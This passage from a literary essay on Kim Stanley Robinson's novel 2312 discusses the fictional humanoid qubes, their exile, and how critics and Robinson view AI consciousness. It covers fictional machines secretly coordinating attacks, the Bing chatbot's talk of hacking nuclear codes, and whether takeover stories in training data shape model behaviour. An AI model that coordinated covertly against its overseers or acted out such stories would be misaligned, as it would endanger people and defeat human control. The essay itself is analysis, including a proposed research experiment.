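3. They pass for people, so nobody can keep watch on them while they are free.
4. They may be conscious, so destroying them might be killing.
5. A starship puts them out of reach without destroying them, and removes the people who could build more.

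The worry about killing is the most conjectural of these. The main evidence for it is that the authorities didn't simply dismantle the qubes.

KimStanleyRobinson.info calls the exile a punishment. That may be fair for the designer, but if Genette is right about the qubes, punishing them makes no sense, and their exile has to be a quarantine. A quarantine requires some reason to think that each of those shut away is dangerous, even if none of them is guilty. The round-up was aimed at every humanoid qube in the solar system. That would include the Quantum Walk narrator, which seems to do little except hide, watch people and think about ecology.

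Inspector Genette worked on Mars for 40 years before being exiled for a crime that somebody else committed, and Mars lifts the sentence once it is rid of its qubes. Genette gains from the round-up, and also from the fact that an ordinary exile can end. A starship would be much harder to call back. Robinson told Lightspeed that he wanted the book to make the point that the stars are too far away, so the passengers will probably spend the rest of their lives in a sealed habitat. Collins describes their fate as disconnection, though not "in a terminal sense".

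Wahram's remark about X-rays also weakens the claim that nobody could keep watch on the humanoids. The authorities could have scanned travellers and registered any qubes they found. A defender of the exile would rightly answer that an X-ray shows what something is, not what it plans. But an X-ray wouldn't show what Pauline or Wang's qube plans either, and both stay. Wahram even asks Pauline to marry him when he proposes to Swan, as Duchamp points out.

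The best defence of this double standard is that somebody else wrote Pauline's decision rule, while the humanoids write their own. But if Pauline contacted Wang's qube on its own initiative before the attack on Venus, the difference between the two kinds of machine is too small to justify the exile.

The plan may not be safe either. It confines the people who know how to make humanoid qubes with a large number of self-programming ones, and leaves nobody to supervise them. Anyone who feared these machines might have preferred to keep them under watch. McClelland discusses a proposal to avoid the dilemma by not building machines that might be conscious. Exiling the designer crudely enforces that rule for future machines, but the 400 already exist.

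Wahram, who helped to arrest the designer, raises the deepest objection. Libarynth quotes his thoughts about qubes that may have escaped, each one damaged, dangerous and "detached from any other consciousness, solitary and afraid". He ends the thought with "just like everyone else". The word "other" implies that the qube is conscious, and "afraid" contradicts the group's own finding. Wahram has no new evidence on either point and is only imagining such a life.

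His comparison doesn't depend on the qube feeling anything, though. Plenty of people are damaged, dangerous and alone, and a decent society doesn't lock them up until they've done something wrong. An ordinary lonely person can't work out the orbits of a pebble mob unaided, which is a reasonable objection, but an ordinary person with a qube can, and people probably approved the attack on Venus.

The exile is also incomplete, because a lab assistant had let some of the humanoids go. When one of them runs into Zasha in New Jersey, Swan lets it go. Collins writes that she lets "some" get away, while KimStanleyRobinson.info mentions only this one. The second Quantum Walk chapter contains the fishing term "catch and release".

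Swan knows no more than Genette about what this qube feels or will do, and if it is dangerous, other people will suffer for her decision. But she has had a qube in her head for years, and she has already helped one stranger evade the authorities on Earth. The qube's freedom isn't very secure anyway, since the next X-ray machine could reveal what it is.

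## How critics, Robinson and AI-risk writers have read the book

*2312* won the Nebula and was nominated for the Hugo, Arthur C. Clarke and British Science Fiction Association awards. It also made the honour list of the James Tiptree, Jr. Award, which is for fiction that explores gender. Reviewers were more divided. Jeff VanderMeer, in the Los Angeles Times review *Kim Stanley Robinson's '2312' a masterful, moving vision* (2012), thought it might be Robinson's finest novel, and Choire Sicha called it "brilliant" in Slate. In the Guardian, M. John Harrison found the ending "contrived". Kirkus Reviews dismissed the book as "another textbook disguised as a novel", and in 2025 the reviewer James Nicoll called it "dreadful", with science "so terrible as to be painful to read". The Extract that gives a qube 185 searches instead of 185 million would support his complaint about the science.

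The qubes were a side issue in much of this criticism. VanderMeer ranked Swan and Wahram among the greatest odd couples in science fiction and valued the qubes mainly for suspense, since Swan has to wonder about the one in her own head. Ernest Yanarella, a political scientist who reviewed the book for Strange Horizons in June 2012, criticized its terraforming at length as human arrogance towards the rest of the solar system. He mentioned the qubes only in a list of technical breakthroughs.

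Yanarella saw machines as having a large part in the novel's history because he took its "Accelerando" to be the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI starts to improve itself beyond human control. Little in the plot supports this reading. Humans still run most of the governments, own the firms and quarrel over the sunshield, and Wang's map shows the power of qubes alongside human power.

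### The weakest part or the centre

Stefan Raets reviewed the novel for Tor.com on the day of its US release, and the review is now on Far Beyond Reality. He called the qubes the third pillar of the book, after the romance and the future history, but thought their plot line "the weakest aspect of an otherwise stunning novel". When a reader commented that the stream-of-consciousness chapters had done nothing for them, Raets agreed, partly because the qube story had affected him less than the other two pillars. He also listed dangerous AI among the themes already familiar to readers.

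He has a point about the plot, since Genette solves most of it by inference and the people behind the attacks barely appear. But the complaint about familiarity applies better to the popular summary than to the book. In the book, people ask a machine how to get rid of something, receive an atrocious answer and probably act on it, which is a less familiar story than machines turning on their makers.

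In a 2022 review for the Complete Review, M. A. Orthofer objected that readers never see the plotters' side of the story. The investigators work out what is going on, deal with it and are happy to clear away what remains, which Orthofer called "a bit of a lost opportunity". The review describes the Extracts and the Lists but leaves out the Quantum Walk chapters, which show one humanoid qube's thoughts. Those chapters don't answer the objection, because their narrator says nothing about planning an attack. A chapter from Lakshmi's or the designer's point of view might have settled who understood the plan and who approved it.

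Duchamp, reviewing the book for Strange Horizons, in effect defended that gap. She connected the attacks with privilege. Swan's freedom to roam the solar system depends on wealth that most people on Earth don't have, and such privilege attracts resentment and possibly terrorism. Extreme wealth and the power to make decisions that endanger huge numbers of people also exist in the novel, but Robinson keeps them at the edges, "deprived even of antagonist status". Duchamp considered this a political triumph because the people with that wealth and power don't dominate the story.

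Her argument explains why Lakshmi stays in the background. It also suggests how the book came to be known for a machine conspiracy. If the human culprits are indistinct and the humanoid qubes are vivid, readers will remember the qubes. Boing Boing's enthusiastic review, *Kim Stanley Robinson's 2312* (2012), describes Alex's network as a secret cabal devoted to "rooting out rogue 'qubes'" that have become sentient and may have killed her. The review adds that the qube conspiracy is far from the whole book, but it mentions no human suspects. Orthofer, by contrast, says that Alex apparently died of natural causes.

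Collins took the qubes more seriously than any of these reviewers did. He is an anthropologist who studies groups of both human and non-human agents, and he read *2312* as a meditation on networks. In his account, the central conflict is between connecting and disconnecting. Qubes that coordinate in secret are a threat, but the Mondragon Accord and the return of the animals to Earth also depend on many separate parties working together. Swan, who has a qube in her head and alien microbes in her gut, "refuses to practice network hygiene".

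Collins's essay compares the pebble mob to the animals' descent. In both, thousands of small objects arrive from space at once, each insignificant alone. The likeness is surely deliberate, but it is weaker as a point about agency. The pebbles don't communicate or agree to anything; they follow orbits that somebody calculated in advance. The terraria that send the animals have inhabitants who have to be persuaded and could refuse. A qube conspiracy would have to resemble the animals' descent, with many parties choosing to cooperate, and the pebble mob is not evidence of such cooperation.

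Collins also wondered whether the humanoid qubes matter after all, and whether they might have written the historical fragments between the chapters. The Extract about quantum searching counts against this, because it underestimates the number of searches by a factor of a million, and a quantum computer should know its own speed. The mistake is presumably Robinson's own, so it doesn't rule the idea out, but there is little evidence for the idea either. Collins's best evidence is Genette's remark that somebody is still recording history "down to the level of every person and qube", which includes qubes in the record but doesn't suggest that they wrote it.

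In *Kim Stanley Robinson's 2312* (Green Man Review, 2023), Gary Whitehouse called AI the issue "most pivotal to the plot" and the most relevant one for readers that year. ChatGPT had come out since Raets read the book in 2012, and a talking assistant that might be passing on its owner's secrets no longer seemed like stock science fiction. Whitehouse also paid attention to the qubes' ordinary work, which includes running harvesters, factories, habitats and ships. Summaries that focus on the attacks tend to leave this work out, although a society that relies on qubes for its air and food has more to fear from a fault in them than from a few hundred impostors.

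Academic interest in the qubes is modest. Martín's 2022 article in *Science Fiction Studies* is about posthuman sexuality, gender and romance, and discusses Pauline as one of Swan's modifications. The two university theses by Heinonen and Mihelich-Morissette examine in more depth who made and used the humanoids. Both mainly blame people, as Robinson tends to do when interviewers ask him about AI.

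### Robinson on computers and history

In 2012 Robinson told Lightspeed that people overestimate how much will a computer might have. He was blunter in an interview with Dave Haeselin of Public Books, when *Aurora* (2015) was his latest novel. A starship's AI narrates much of that book. In the excerpt e-flux Conversations published as *Kim Stanley Robinson on AI and the future of history*, Robinson said he expected talking computers to remain tools that would not be conscious in the way human brains are or be in a good position to act in the world. He then recalled that the AI in *Aurora* does a fair job of controlling its ship and steps in to stop a civil war. He concluded that there will be no Singularity and that humans will "remain the responsible parties when it comes to history".

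The remark about acting in the world looks outdated now that companies let AI agents write and run software by themselves. The claim about responsibility is harder to disprove because it is both a forecast and a judgement. Robinson forecasts that people will go on making the decisions that matter, and he may be wrong. He also judges that people must answer for what happens, which could remain true even if machines made most of the decisions, because people would have handed those decisions over.

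*2312* supports the judgement better than the forecast. Lakshmi wanted the sunshield gone and her faction stood to gain, so people can be held responsible for the attack on Venus. But the humans in the novel are also responsible for much that they don't decide. The qubes of the Mondragon Accord correct its economic plan several times a second, much faster than any committee could review the changes, and Pauline may have helped to save Venus on its own initiative.

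Robinson returned to the subject in early 2023 on *Seldon Crisis*, Joel McKinnon's podcast about Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories. He said that he names nearly all his "pseudo-sentience computers" Pauline, after a kind of guiding spirit in a Robert Browning poem. Duchamp had kept wondering why Swan's qube shared its name with an AI in the Mars trilogy, and whether readers should look for a parallel between the owners. The name seems to be a habit and a private joke. The word "pseudo" suggests that Robinson thinks even his most charming computers only imitate sentience.

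He also repeated what he had told Public Books, that the Turing test is a low bar because people are so easily fooled. He expected the next generation of chatbots to pass it for a while and then, presumably, give themselves away. Jones and Bergen's experiments two years later support the first part of this prediction, but their conversations lasted only five minutes, so they provide little evidence about whether chatbots would eventually give themselves away.

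### A tool with an inner voice

Given these opinions, it is odd that Robinson wrote the Quantum Walk chapters, and odder that he then had a machine narrate most of a novel. He told McKinnon that *Aurora* was becoming a depressing "prison novel" until he dreamed that the ship asked to narrate it. He threw out his drafts and rewrote everything except the first and last chapters from the ship's point of view. The ship's computer has to learn which events of a long voyage are significant, partly by reading novels. It calls itself "we" until the very end of its narration, when it switches to "I". Robinson was willing to call it alive because of its autonomous functions and its consciousness, and described the joy of writing a stream of consciousness for a mind just coming into being.

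None of this contradicts what Robinson says about real computers. He told Public Books that imagining the consequences of a quantum computer gave him "license" to make it far quicker and more complex than anything likely in our time. The quantum hardware serves the same purpose in *2312*. It can't explain why a machine would have a mind, but it makes the qubes different enough from present computers that Robinson can suppose they have minds without taking a position on whether present computers do.

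The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Kim Stanley Robinson on the Value of Science Fiction*, gives a more general reason why novelists do this. Fictional robots that talk fluently are nearly always conscious, and he suspects this is because of the demands of storytelling. A conscious robot is more interesting, and more is at stake when somebody threatens it. A robot that only acts conscious is also very hard to portray. On film it is nearly impossible, and in prose the writer has to keep interrupting the story to remind the reader that the robot isn't conscious. Schwitzgebel has published stories about such robots himself. He argues that if AI turns out not to be conscious, science fiction will have misled its readers.

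Schwitzgebel considers Robinson perhaps the least affected by such pressures among the great science fiction writers of our time, because Robinson tries to stay within what is scientifically plausible and often replaces plot with lists and miniature treatises. Schwitzgebel wrote this when he had just started reading *The Ministry for the Future*, Robinson's 2020 novel about climate change. *2312* has lists and treatises too, but the compliment doesn't fit its Quantum Walk chapters, which put the reader inside a fugitive machine, where it is very hard not to assume that somebody is having the experience. Robinson took out the punctuation and nearly all the feeling, but the machine still seems like a person, though a strange one.

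Readers can resist the impression that the narrator is conscious. Kirkus described the same chapters as the "mental processes" of the humanoid qubes but maintained that qubes had not reached true sentience, which treats the monologue as a record of computation. Robinson may have wanted to allow both readings, or he may simply have enjoyed the voice, as he enjoyed the ship's. His interviews can't settle whether the narrator is conscious. He told Sam Matey (2026) that he would like people to read his novels "as if they have some autonomy of their own", so a reader can find the narrator conscious whatever Robinson thinks of chatbots.

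An anonymous commenter on Schwitzgebel's post pointed out another distortion. Fiction usually has one godlike computer or a small population of robots that live about as long as people do, whereas real AI seems to be heading for enormous numbers of short-lived systems that are hard to tell apart or even count. Schwitzgebel agreed that a few lasting characters are easier to write. *2312* has both kinds of AI. Pauline and the 400 humanoids are the traditional kind, each housed in a body or a head. The qubes that plan the economy have no names, and the reader never learns how many there are or where one stops and the next begins. They appear mostly in the Extracts, which Kirkus counted as padding.

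### Little trace in writing about AI risk

People who write about the dangers of AI seem to have made almost no use of *2312*. Nothing about the qubes seems to have spread as widely as the novel's term "the Dithering", its name for the years from 2005 to 2060, because people then did so little about climate change. Journalists, environmentalists and climate scientists have taken up the term, according to *Kim Stanley Robinson won't read aloud his climate disaster scene* (Prengaman, 2026).

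Schwitzgebel's post about Robinson discusses whether fiction misleads people about conscious machines. Neither he nor his commenters mention the qubes, which would have been an obvious example. They instead discuss Asimov's robots and his computer Multivac, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, and the androids of *Star Trek*, *Star Wars* and *Alien*. This is only one blog discussion, so it is weak evidence that people don't associate the book with AI.

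The neglect is understandable, because a writer who needs an example of a badly specified goal wants one that takes two sentences, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and converts the whole world into them. To use the equivalent in *2312*, a writer would have to explain a sunshield, a property scheme and an inspector's theory, and it would still be uncertain at the end whether people approved the plan. That uncertainty makes the novel a poor illustration but probably a better guide to a real investigation, in which nobody would have a clear record of what the machine was asked and who read the answer.

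### Machines that repeat stories

Robinson addressed the subject most directly in the podcast. McKinnon brought up a New York Times journalist's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had declared its love for the journalist and talked about hacking nuclear codes. He asked whether people had unwittingly prompted AI to be dystopian, since so much writing about it is frightening. Robinson agreed at once. He guessed that there are a thousand dystopias for every utopia, or perhaps a hundred, but said he didn't know. He said that an AI asked what it wants will look through the essays, warnings and science fiction about AI and reply that it wants to take over the world and blow it up.

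The episode opens with a clip of this answer that ends at "that's what it's been trained to want". In the full conversation, Robinson's next sentence is "It doesn't want it." He is saying that the machine has no desires and is reciting ours, but without that sentence he seems to be warning that stories give machines bad desires. He called the machine "a mirror up to nature", with no judgement of its own. He raises the similar question of whether a programmed purpose is a will in his Extract, and in 2023 his answer for chatbots was no.

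He got one part of the mechanism wrong when he imagined the AI searching a file of stories each time somebody asks it a question. A language model doesn't need to look anything up. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, and the model then uses those numbers to compose its answers. The stories have therefore already influenced the model before anyone types a question. This makes his worry more serious, because a user can't remove that influence by telling the model to ignore the stories.

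It also affects an experiment he proposed. He said British science fiction is friendlier to thinking machines than American science fiction, partly because of Iain M. Banks, whose Culture novels are full of witty and benevolent computers. He suggested telling ChatGPT to base its answers only on *Interzone*, a British magazine, and not on its American counterparts, to see whether the answers changed. They probably would, but that would show only that the model can imitate *Interzone*. To find out how stories affect a model, researchers would have to train two models on the same text, but leave the takeover stories out for one, and then compare the models' behavior as well as their descriptions of themselves.

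Behaviour matters more here than Robinson allowed. "It doesn't want it" is reassuring about a chatbot that can only talk, but a system that can send messages and run programs might act out a takeover story without wanting anything, and its lack of desire wouldn't help the people it harmed. The same goes for the qubes in Genette's theory.

*2312* would sit awkwardly in such a collection of stories. Raets thought its future resembled an early, smaller version of Banks's Culture, and Pauline, who lectures Swan on rhetoric and helps to save Venus, would fit in well there. The humanoid qubes belong more to the American tradition that Robinson complained about. A model trained on the whole novel would learn about helpful qubes, dangerous ones and one that mostly thinks about ecology. But people write about a well-known novel far more often than they reprint it, so web training data may include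 many summaries for every copy of the text, and from those a model would learn about rogue qubes and killer quantum computers.
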